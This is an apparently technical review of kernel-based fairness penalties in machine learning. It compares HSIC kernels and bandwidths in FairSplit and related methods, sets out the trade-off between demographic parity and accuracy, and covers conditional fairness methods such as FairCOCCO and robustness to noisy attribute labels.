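| Gaussian | 71% | 11% | 0.5% |
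| Matérn 3/2 | 71% | 34% | 9% |
| Laplacian | 72% | 58% | 52% |

At σ = 5, the Gaussian penalty responds almost entirely to differences in means, and the Matérn penalty responds mostly to them. The Laplacian penalty at this bandwidth responds about half as strongly to a difference in spread as to a difference in means.

This could explain the CelebA results. FairSplit's final layer is linear, so the gap in its average output depends only on the group means of the embedding. When a penalty also acts on other differences, part of its effect goes toward changes that do not affect this gap. That would explain the Laplacian result and the larger gap at σ = 2, where the Gaussian kernel is least linear. This explanation is an inference, because Shkabrii and colleagues did not measure which differences remained in the embedding.

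### A fixed weight does not mean a fixed strength

Shkabrii and colleagues tuned FairSplit's four loss weights with a Gaussian kernel at σ = 5 and kept them for all the other rows. With a plain HSIC penalty, fixed weights would make the comparison almost meaningless, because the size of the penalty depends on the kernel and bandwidth. In the nearly linear range, widening the kernel from σ = 2 to σ = 10 divides plain HSIC by 25. In the separated case at σ = 5, the Laplacian penalty is 24 times as large as the Gaussian one.

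FairSplit uses normalised HSIC, which dampens the effect of such changes. If everyone in a batch is equally far apart, which is nearly true with many independent features of variance 1, and both kernels scale distances in the same way, then at σ = 5 the non-zero eigenvalues of the centred kernel matrix are about 0.04 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.25 for the Laplacian, a sixfold difference. With a normalising constant $n\epsilon$ of 0.1, the normalised eigenvalues are 0.28 and 0.71, a 2.5-fold difference. The Laplacian eigenvalues are also closer to their limit of 1, where the penalty responds less to changes in the features.

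The small effect of bandwidth in plain HSIC, where a 25-fold change moved the gap by only 4 points, fits this account. But a weaker penalty does not fully explain the Laplacian result. It should have moved average precision back towards the 84.5 of standard training, but average precision fell further. The kernel also appears twice in FairSplit, in the penalty on the Fair Space and in the reward for dependence in the Sensitive Space, so a new kernel changes the balance between them. The experiment therefore tests FairSplit, and an ordinary HSIC penalty might give different results.

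A fair comparison would retune the two HSIC weights and the bandwidth separately for each kernel, choose the settings on validation data, and compare the kernels at equal average precision. Five values for each of the three settings, three kernels and five seeds make 1,875 runs. A FairSplit run on CelebA took 32 seconds, so the full set would take about 17 hours on one GPU. The comparison would also include a linear kernel, because the theorem behind FairSplit uses one and the ablation leaves it out.

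There is better evidence that, because the kernel divides squared distances by the number of features, one bandwidth can work for embeddings of different sizes. Shkabrii and colleagues kept σ = 5 and all their other settings while replacing the image encoder with four others, whose embeddings had 512 to 2,048 features. With these encoders, FairSplit cut the parity gap by 38% to 65% on CelebA and by 45% to 56% on UTKFace. The settings suited some encoders better than others. With MobileNetV4-S, average precision on CelebA fell from 84.0 to 74.7, a larger loss than the 95% rule allows.

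### The opposite ranking on Adult

Liu and colleagues varied the kernel in their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, which uses the same kernel averages that HSIC uses when there are two groups. They trained on the Adult dataset with sex as the sensitive attribute, σ = 1 and a fixed penalty weight.

| Kernel | Parity gap | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplacian | 3.3 | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| Gaussian | 5.6 | 84.7 | 85.8 |
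| Polynomial, degree 2 | 6.5 | 85.1 | 86.3 |

Here the Laplacian kernel left the smallest gap, the reverse of the CelebA result. The strength of the penalty can explain much of this, because the penalty is not normalised for the kernel's width and acts on a single probability. If everyone in one group has the same score and everyone in the other scores $d$ higher, the divergence is $2d/\sigma$ with a Laplacian kernel and $d^2/\sigma^2$ with a Gaussian one. With $\sigma = 1$, these are 0.8 and 0.16 for groups 0.4 apart, and 0.1 and 0.0025 for groups 0.05 apart. At the same weight, the Laplacian penalty is therefore much stronger, particularly once the gap is small, and it should give a smaller gap and lower accuracy, as it did. The polynomial kernel does not fit this pattern, because its divergence for scores of 0.3 and 0.7 is 0.21, more than the Gaussian kernel's, yet it left a slightly larger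 gap. Liu and colleagues give no standard deviations for this experiment, so a difference of 0.9 points may be chance.

Their bandwidth experiment used the same task, and standard training had a gap of 16.5 points and an accuracy of 85.6%.

| Bandwidth σ | Parity gap | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 24.8 | 84.5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 24.8 | 84.9 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 76.9 | 90.4 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 82.1 | 90.8 |
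| 10 | 20.3 | 85.5 | 91.2 |
| 15 | 16.4 | 84.5 | 90.8 |
| 20 | 19.4 | 85.0 | 90.7 |

The table does not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the method is "not hypersensitive" to the bandwidth, or their recommendation of a value such as σ = 10. From σ = 5 upwards, the gap is about as large as under standard training or larger, so the penalty had stopped reducing it. The calculation predicts this, since widening the kernel from 1 to 10 divides the divergence by 100 while the weight stays the same. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty left a gap of only 2.4 points on this task in their main results, so those runs must have used a different combination of weight and bandwidth.

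The results at narrow bandwidths are also hard to interpret. A network that predicts a high income for everyone in Adult gets an accuracy of 24.8%, because 24.8% of the people have one. Liu and colleagues call this "a nearly random classifier", but an AUC of about 85% means that the scores still ranked people well and had only moved above the cut-off. A different threshold might have restored the accuracy. A network that predicts a high income for everyone would also have no parity gap, but the reported gap is 3.4 points. The two experiments also give different accuracies for the Gaussian kernel at σ = 1, with 84.7% in the kernel comparison and 24.8% in the bandwidth table.

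Liu and colleagues also compared dependence measures on Adult, and their comparison doubles as a test of HSIC kernels because distance covariance is HSIC with distance kernels, up to a constant factor. They trained the same network with each penalty and tuned the weights by the same procedure. The distance covariance penalty gave a parity gap of 4.8 points and an accuracy of 82.3%, which is worse on both measures than the 2.7 points and 82.9% of their ordinary HSIC penalty, presumably with a Gaussian kernel. Because a wide Laplacian kernel approximates the distance kernel, this result agrees with the CelebA ablation and suggests that the Laplacian kernel's lead in the fixed-weight test came from the strength of its penalty.

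### The settings that a search selected

For the HSIC penalty on predictions, Shkabrii and colleagues searched over the weight and the bandwidth together, and the search selected these settings.

| Dataset | Penalty weight η | Bandwidth σ | η/σ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| COMPAS | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| CelebA | 50 | 5 | 2 |
| UTKFace | 300 | 5 | 12 |

If the kernel acts on probabilities, η/σ² in the last column is roughly the weight that a linear kernel would need for the same effect. These linear equivalents span a factor of 100, while the weights themselves span a factor of six. The smallest weight is on CelebA, where reducing the gap lowers accuracy considerably because the base rates for men and women differ by 40 points.

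The selected bandwidths are weak evidence of which kernel is best. On probabilities, a weight of 50 with σ = 5 is nearly the same penalty as a weight of 2 with σ = 1, so a search can select either. By contrast, the weights on FairSplit's normalised penalty ranged only from 0.3 to 1.5, with σ fixed at 2 for tabular data and 5 for images.

Shkabrii and colleagues describe the prediction-level method as penalising dependence between "predicted labels" and the attribute, which fits probabilities but doesn't exclude logits. The choice has a large effect. With σ = 5, the method applied to probabilities is nearly a penalty on the squared gap between the groups' mean scores, but applied to logits it would also respond to differences in spread. For example, if one group's logits are all 0 and the other's are split evenly between −4 and 4, the means are equal, but the penalty is still 34% of what it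 would be if one group's logits were all −2 and the other's all 2.

The reported gaps slightly favour probabilities. With one-hot groups, the earlier squared-error formula predicts that 51% of the gap remains on CelebA and 3% on Adult, if the linear equivalents in the table are right. The observed shares were 45% and 10%. This evidence is weak because the networks were trained with a different loss, and the formula failed badly when one group was rare.

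Whether a nearly linear penalty is a defect depends on the goal. Petrulionyte and colleagues argue that full independence is sometimes too strict, for example when a lender wants comparable average credit scores across groups but doesn't need the whole distributions to match. Penalising differences in spread and tails can then reduce accuracy even after the averages are equal. A linear kernel suits that goal and has no bandwidth to tune. A penalty meant to equalise selection rates at every cut-off needs a kernel narrow enough to detect differences in spread. The searches by Shkabrii and colleagues selected settings by the gap at a single cut-off, so they could not favour a kernel for detecting those differences.

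### Normalising the kernel on the attribute

The experiments so far changed the kernel on the network's outputs or embedding. Li and colleagues tested a change on the attribute's side in a second simulation, which takes its design from Pérez-Suay and colleagues:

$$y = x^2 + s^2 + \varepsilon, \qquad x \mid s \sim \mathcal N(\ln|s|,\,\sigma_x^2), \qquad s \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma_s^2).$$

The feature $x$ depends on the size of the attribute $s$ but not on its sign, so any prediction from $x$ alone has the same average at $s$ and $-s$, and its covariance with $s$ is zero. HSIC with a linear kernel on $s$ would then be zero even if the prediction depended on $s$, so the simulation requires a non-linear kernel on $s$.

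Li and colleagues compared ordinary kernel ridge regression, the plain HSIC penalty and the version that normalises the attribute's side. They ran 50 trials with 700 training and 700 test points each, tried 25 penalty weights from $10^{-7}$ to 1,000, and chose the input kernel's bandwidth and the ridge penalty by cross-validation. They measured the dependence of the predictions on $s$ with both HSIC and mutual information. The normalised penalty gave a lower error for the same dependence on both measures, an improvement they describe as substantial.

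The shape of the dependence may explain the result. If a model predicted $x^2$, its average at a given $s$ would be $(\ln|s|)^2$ plus a constant. As $|s|$ increases from zero, this average falls steeply to its minimum at $|s|=1$, then rises slowly. A wide Gaussian kernel on $s$ gives little weight to the narrow peak at $s=0$, whereas the normalised penalty includes all the variance that $s$ explains.

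The normalised version also did better when HSIC was the measure, which is more surprising. With the same kernels, the model trained with the plain penalty has, by construction, the lowest HSIC on the training data of any model with the same combined error and complexity penalty. The normalised version's advantage must therefore come from better generalisation to the test points, from different settings chosen in cross-validation, or from measuring HSIC with different kernels than in training. Li and colleagues do not separate these possibilities. Their result is a reason to normalise a continuous attribute's kernel, but it doesn't help in choosing a kernel for the predictions, because that kernel was linear throughout.

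### Whether wide kernels explain the probe results

FairSplit, which used wide kernels, weakened linear probes much more than neural ones. A wide Gaussian kernel responds little to non-linear information. If the features have a variance of 1, the products of pairs of features carry $1/(2\sigma^2)$ as much weight in the kernel as the features themselves, or 12.5% at σ = 2, 2% at σ = 5 and 0.5% at σ = 10. With 512 features, that weight is also spread over 131,328 squares and products, which can hardly be measured individually with a batch of 128 photographs.

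Wide kernels could therefore explain why neural probes still recovered a lot of information about the sensitive attribute, but the comparison across datasets doesn't confirm this. With σ = 2, the neural probe became clearly less accurate on COMPAS but barely changed on Adult, and with σ = 5 it became less accurate on UTKFace. If bandwidth were the main cause, Adult, with its narrower kernel, should have shown a clearer drop than UTKFace. The datasets also differ in many other ways, including the number of groups and how easily the inputs reveal the attribute.

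FairSplit's short training is a competing explanation, and normalisation complicates the matter because it can amplify the kernel's weaker non-linear part.

Training neural probes on the models from the bandwidth sweep would distinguish between these explanations. If wide kernels are responsible, the probes' accuracy should fall as σ decreases from 10 to 2, and be lower still with the Laplacian kernel, which does not become linear at any width. If accuracy stays the same across the sweep, the short training or the normalisation is the more likely cause.

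## Costs in accuracy and in equal error rates

Demographic parity conflicts with accuracy whenever the groups' recorded base rates differ, and the conflict has a minimum size whatever method trains the model. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this in a few lines. For group $g$, let $\pi_g$ be the base rate, $r_g$ the share of people the model selects and $e_g$ the share it gets wrong. If the model selects 20% of a group in which 30% are positive, it has missed at least 10% of the group, so $|\pi_g-r_g|\le e_g$. Going from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ by way of $r_0$ and $r_1$ can't be shorter than going directly, so

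$$e_0+e_1 \;\ge\; |\pi_0-\pi_1|-|r_0-r_1| .$$

The two error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the parity gap.

In the Adult data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women are high earners, a gap of 19.7 points. Suppose a model could identify every high earner but had to select the same share of each sex. If it selects 31.0% of both, it is right about every man and wrong about 19.7% of the women. If it selects 11.3% of both, it is right about every woman and wrong about 19.7% of the men. For any share in between, the error rates for men and women add up to 19.7%. Men make up 67% of the records, so the overall error is 6.4% in the first case and 13.3% in the second. Minimising overall error therefore means that all the mistakes are about women, the smaller group.

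The inequality gives only a lower bound on the cost. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on Adult with an adversary instead of HSIC, but the theorem applies to any method. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the lower bound is 19.7 minus the parity gap.

| Adversary's weight | Parity gap | Floor on the sum of error rates | Actual sum | Overall error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
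| 0 (standard training) | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 | 20.1 |

Income is hard to predict, so the standard network already made more mistakes than exact parity would require. Closing most of the parity gap raised the overall error by only 0.9 points. Raising the penalty weight from 5 to 50 then added 3.5 points of error but barely reduced the gap. The difference between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 to 11.2 points, so a smaller parity gap did not make the model equally accurate for both sexes.

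The floor disappears when the parity gap is larger than the base-rate gap. Shkabrii and colleagues use this to explain a result on CelebA, where standard training had a parity gap of 52.8 points against a base-rate gap of 40. Adversarial debiasing reduced the parity gap to 45.9 points without lowering average precision, which the theorem allows. Each further point of reduction below 40 would raise the floor.

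A similar inequality applies to internal representations. If a representation has the same distribution in both groups, any classifier trained on it has error rates in the two groups that add up to at least the base-rate gap. Completely removing sex from an embedding of the Adult data would therefore limit the accuracy of any income model later trained on that embedding.

### Changing only the base-rate gap

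Comparisons between datasets can't isolate the effect of the base-rate gap because the datasets differ in many other ways. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore ran FairSplit on a single task, predicting whether a person in CelebA is smiling, with frozen CLIP features and unchanged loss weights. They resampled the four combinations of sex and label to vary the base-rate gap while keeping the overall share of smiling people, the share of each sex and the sample size the same.

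| Base-rate gap | Parity gap, standard | Parity gap, FairSplit | Loss of average precision | Floor on the sum of error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 | 17.6 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 |

The loss of average precision rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points, partly because FairSplit closed more points of the gap when there were more to close. But from a base-rate gap of 15 upwards, the loss per point closed also grew, from 0.14 points of average precision at a gap of 15 to 0.26 at a gap of 45. It was 0.27 at a gap of 5, perhaps because the method loses a little precision however small the gap is. The experiment measures average precision, so it does not test the inequality itself, which concerns error rates at a cut-off.

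Smiling is also an easy task, with an average precision of about 97.5 under standard training. A nearly perfect classifier makes few mistakes to begin with, so the performance lost by enforcing parity should be easier to see here than on Adult.

### Why the equal opportunity gap can rise or fall

A parity penalty changes both the number of errors and who receives them. On Adult, the HSIC penalty on predictions cut the parity gap from 19.4 to 1.9 points but raised the equal opportunity gap from 9.3 to 27.8. On CelebA, it cut the equal opportunity gap from 36.8 to 3.3 points.

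To see how both can happen, let group 1 be the one with the higher base rate. Let $t_g$ be the share of truly positive people in group $g$ whom the model selects, and $f_g$ the share of truly negative people. The parity gap splits exactly into three parts:

$$r_1-r_0=(\pi_1-\pi_0)(t_1-f_1)+\pi_0(t_1-t_0)+(1-\pi_0)(f_1-f_0).$$

The parity gap has three parts. The first comes from the difference in base rates and is positive for any model that selects positives more often than negatives. The other two come from treating people with the same label differently depending on their group. A penalty can first remove those differences in treatment, which narrows both the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap. To narrow the parity gap further, it must reverse them, so that the model favours group 0 among people with the same label.

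The reported gaps fit this account. Shkabrii and colleagues report equalised odds as the sum of the gaps among positives and negatives, so subtracting the gap among positives gives the gap among negatives.

| | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Gap among true negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, standard | 19.4 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Adult, HSIC on predictions | 1.9 | 27.8 | 3.3 |
| CelebA, standard | 52.8 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
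| CelebA, HSIC on predictions | 23.9 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

In CelebA, about 68% of the women and 28% of the men have the label "attractive". If the standard network favoured women over men with the same label, that difference in treatment accounts for 38 points of its 52.8-point gap. HSIC removed most of this difference and reduced the gap to 23.9 points, which did not require the network to favour men strongly instead.

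On Adult, differences between men and women with the same income label account for only about 9 points of the 19.4-point gap, but the penalty reduced the whole gap almost to zero. The model must therefore select high-earning women about 28 points more often than high-earning men. The paper reports the sizes of the gaps but not their directions; no other direction is consistent with a model that predicts income this well.

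The seven existing fairness methods in the comparison all raised the equal opportunity gap on Adult, to between 21.8 and 34.2 points, so the effect comes from the goal of parity, not from HSIC. On CelebA, the gap fell as Shkabrii and colleagues raised FairSplit's independence weight to its default value, then rose slightly when they raised it further.

FairSplit is only an apparent exception on Adult. Its parity gap was 1.0 and its equal opportunity gap 8.2, but at the cut-off of 0.5 it selected high-earning men barely more often than low-earning men. With gaps that small and a gap among negatives of about 0.1, the identity limits $t_1-f_1$ to about 10 points, compared with about 53 under standard training. Shkabrii and colleagues note that scores on Adult cluster in a narrow range below 0.5, which would explain this. The small gaps are weak evidence about a cut-off that selects a useful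 number of people, and at the worst cut-off FairSplit's selection gap was 19.8 points.

If the parity gap and both same-label gaps are zero while base rates differ, then $t_1=f_1$, so the model selects people at the same rate whatever their true label.

### Penalising dependence given the true label

One reply is to aim for equalised odds instead, and penalise only the dependence that remains among people with the same label. For a yes-or-no label, the simplest version computes HSIC separately for each label and averages the results:

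$$\sum_{y} P(Y=y)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S\mid Y=y).$$

A perfect classifier gives everyone with the same label the same prediction, so this penalty is zero whatever the base rates are. The conflict with accuracy that Zhao and Gordon describe therefore does not arise.

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that equalised odds splits a sample by label as well as by group. This leaves fewer records for each label. High-earning women are about 3.7% of Adult, or roughly 38 people in a batch of 1,024. Women are also only 15% of high earners, so for the same disparity, HSIC among high earners is about a third as large as it would be with Adult's overall split between the sexes.

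A continuous outcome such as a crime rate can't be split this way, because hardly any two records share a value. *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* instead subtracts the part of the dependence that the label accounts for:

$$V_{ZS\mid Y}=V_{ZS}-V_{ZY}V_{YS},$$

where each $V$ is a normalised cross-covariance operator of the kind in NOCCO. With single numbers, this is the calculation behind a partial correlation. If predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the attribute and 0.6 with the label, and label and attribute have a correlation of 0.5, the result is $0.3-0.6\times0.5=0$.

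This operator can still miss a disparity that changes direction with the label. A model might favour women among high earners and men among low earners, so that the two effects cancel on average. The method, called FairCOCCO, therefore replaces $S$ with the pair $(S,Y)$. With characteristic kernels, the operator is then zero exactly when predictions are independent of the attribute given the label. The operator's squared norm is the training penalty, and a version rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 is a score for comparing models.

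### The FairCOCCO experiments

The FairCOCCO experiments used nine tabular datasets with 649 to 299,285 records, CelebA, and hospital records of sepsis treatment, and results were averaged over ten runs. The kernels were Gaussian with median bandwidths. The main competing methods penalised mutual information or maximal correlation, the largest correlation that any transformations of two variables can reach. Neither penalty handles several attributes of different types, so these methods used a separate term for each attribute, while FairCOCCO used one term for all of them.

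| Data and attributes | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, FairCOCCO | Joint score, standard | Joint score, maximal correlation | Joint score, mutual information | Joint score, FairCOCCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census income: age, sex, race | 95% | 94% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Credit card default: sex, education, marriage | 82% | 81% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Law school: sex, race | 89% | 89% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

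The joint score favours FairCOCCO because it is closely related to the penalty that FairCOCCO minimises. The equal opportunity gap is a more independent check. On the census data, it fell from 24 points to 1 for age (split at the median), from 9 to 2 for sex and from 10 to 2 for race.

Accuracy fell much more in regression. On Communities and Crime, with three racial shares as attributes, the joint score fell from 0.27 to 0.11 while the mean squared error rose from 0.22 to 0.63. The competing methods had slightly larger errors and higher scores. On student grades, no method changed the score much, and FairCOCCO lowered it from 0.16 to 0.14.

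With a single binary attribute, FairCOCCO cut the equal opportunity gap on Adult from 19 to 4 points and lowered accuracy by one point. An older method cut the gap to 1 point, with two points less accuracy. For the "attractive" label in CelebA, the gap fell from 43 to 3 points and accuracy from 82% to 80%. The COMPAS results are doubtful because the standard network had an accuracy of 90%, compared with 69% to 73% for the three older methods in the same table. Its inputs may have included a column that nearly reveals the outcome.

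### Newer conditional methods

Conditioning on the label adds a regression step to the penalty. According to *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), repeating this regression in every batch makes the penalty noisier and less effective on complex tasks. The paper's penalty, CIRCE, does the regression once before training and then only has to remove ordinary dependence, which suits small batches.

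*Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation* (2024) argues that constraining only the prediction is a limited way to achieve equalised odds, and its method also makes the network's representation independent of the attribute given the label.

Other recent methods do not use kernel penalties. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) writes equalised odds as inequalities, with one pair for each combination of group, true class and predicted class. Two groups and three classes require 36 inequalities, and a continuous protected attribute would first have to be divided into bands.

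*FairReweighing* (2025) keeps attributes continuous and gives each training record a weight based on estimated densities. On Communities and Crime, averaged over 20 trials, its measure of dependence given the true crime rate fell from 0.201 to 0.022 for the Black share of the population and from 0.274 to 0.022 for the white share. The share of variance the model explained fell from 64% to 49%. These results can't be used to rank the method against FairCOCCO, whose loss of accuracy looks larger (its squared error nearly tripled), because the two studies measured dependence differently and chose different attributes.

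### Missing and wrong attribute labels

Without changing any settings, Shkabrii and colleagues tested how well FairSplit works on CelebA when some of the training labels for sex are missing or wrong.

| Share of labels affected | Parity gap, labels missing | Parity gap, labels wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |
| 70% | 46.5 | – |

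Standard training had a gap of 52.8, so FairSplit kept about 70% of its improvement when 30% of the labels were missing and none of it when 30% were wrong.

A calculation for two groups explains part of the difference. Flipping each label with probability $q$ multiplies every covariance with the attribute by $1-2q$, and so multiplies HSIC by $(1-2q)^2$. With 10% of the labels wrong, 64% of the penalty remains, and with 30% wrong, 16% remains. In the second case, a weight about six times larger could compensate on average, but the experiment did not include one. Wrong labels also affect the mask that divides the embedding. When many labels are wrong, the groups appear to explain less of each feature's variation, so more of the features that reveal sex can stay in the part that the head reads.

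If the attribute is missing, one can try to predict it. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a method for fine-tuning medical image assistants, suggests doing this for chest X-rays. Existing predictors, trained on other hospitals' images, identified sex with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.98 on two new datasets and estimated age with an average error of about six or seven years. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a similar approach for networks of connected records, where an estimator fills in the missing attributes while the main model trains. The guarantee for this approach holds only if not too many attributes are missing.

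Predicting the missing labels gets some of them wrong, and in the CelebA test wrong labels did more damage than missing ones. The errors are also unlikely to be random. They may fall mainly on people who look unlike the rest of their group, and a penalty that uses those labels would compare the wrong people.

Dropping records with missing attributes is not always necessary. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) handles several attributes at once and applies its constraint only to the subgroups that a person's known attributes define. With 1% of marital status values missing in the Adult dataset, it gave a better trade-off than a baseline that dropped the incomplete records. All these tests remove values at random, but people who decline to state their race or sex may differ from those who answer.

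### Whether parity is the right goal

Critics of demographic parity consider the drop in accuracy a real loss. Zhao and Gordon write that parity may "cripple the utility" of a model when base rates differ, and give criminal justice as a setting where that difference can be large. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) repeats the objection and proposes equal error rates across groups instead, which don't rule out a perfect predictor. The FairCOCCO paper adds that parity permits careless selection within a group, which may hurt fairness in the long run.

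Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026) argue in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* that constraining the whole distribution of predictions can reduce accuracy and is often unnecessary, because fairness concerns tend to apply to particular regions of it. Their method imposes parity only on the tails. A lender, for example, might care about who falls among the lowest scores but not about small differences in the middle.

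Defenders of parity such as Li and colleagues question the labels that critics use to measure accuracy. Shkabrii and colleagues likewise note that a model can reproduce biased labels perfectly and still be unfair.

Whether the lost accuracy reflects real mistakes depends on whether the labels are correct. Suppose 31% of both men and women deserve a positive label, but the records show 31% of men and 11% of women because past decision-makers wrongly rejected some of the women. A model that matches the records has no recorded errors and no recorded equal opportunity gap, yet it selects only 11 of every 31 deserving women, a true gap of 65 points. A model that selects everyone who deserves a positive label satisfies parity, and its recorded error rate among women is 20%, exactly the floor in the theorem. Those recorded errors are the women whom past decision-makers wrongly rejected. If the records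 are correct, the same 20% are real mistakes, and in lending they could be loans that people can't repay.

*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) tested how far such errors in the data can undermine a fairness measure. On each of a range of benchmark datasets, the researchers trained 18 classifiers, combining three model types with six fairness constraints, and calculated how much each measure could change under realistic amounts of measurement bias. Every measure except demographic parity was significantly sensitive. Demographic parity is robust to wrong labels because it compares predictions with group membership and never uses the label, but this doesn't show that equal selection rates are just.

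The penalty can also condition on variables other than the label. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020) requires independence given a set of "fair" variables, which may legitimately affect the decision. For example, an employer might compare only applicants for the same job, which allows overall selection rates to differ if men and women apply for different jobs. Conditioning on the job avoids relying on past hiring decisions, but someone has to decide which variables are legitimate. If discrimination also shaped who applied for which job, this approach would hide it.
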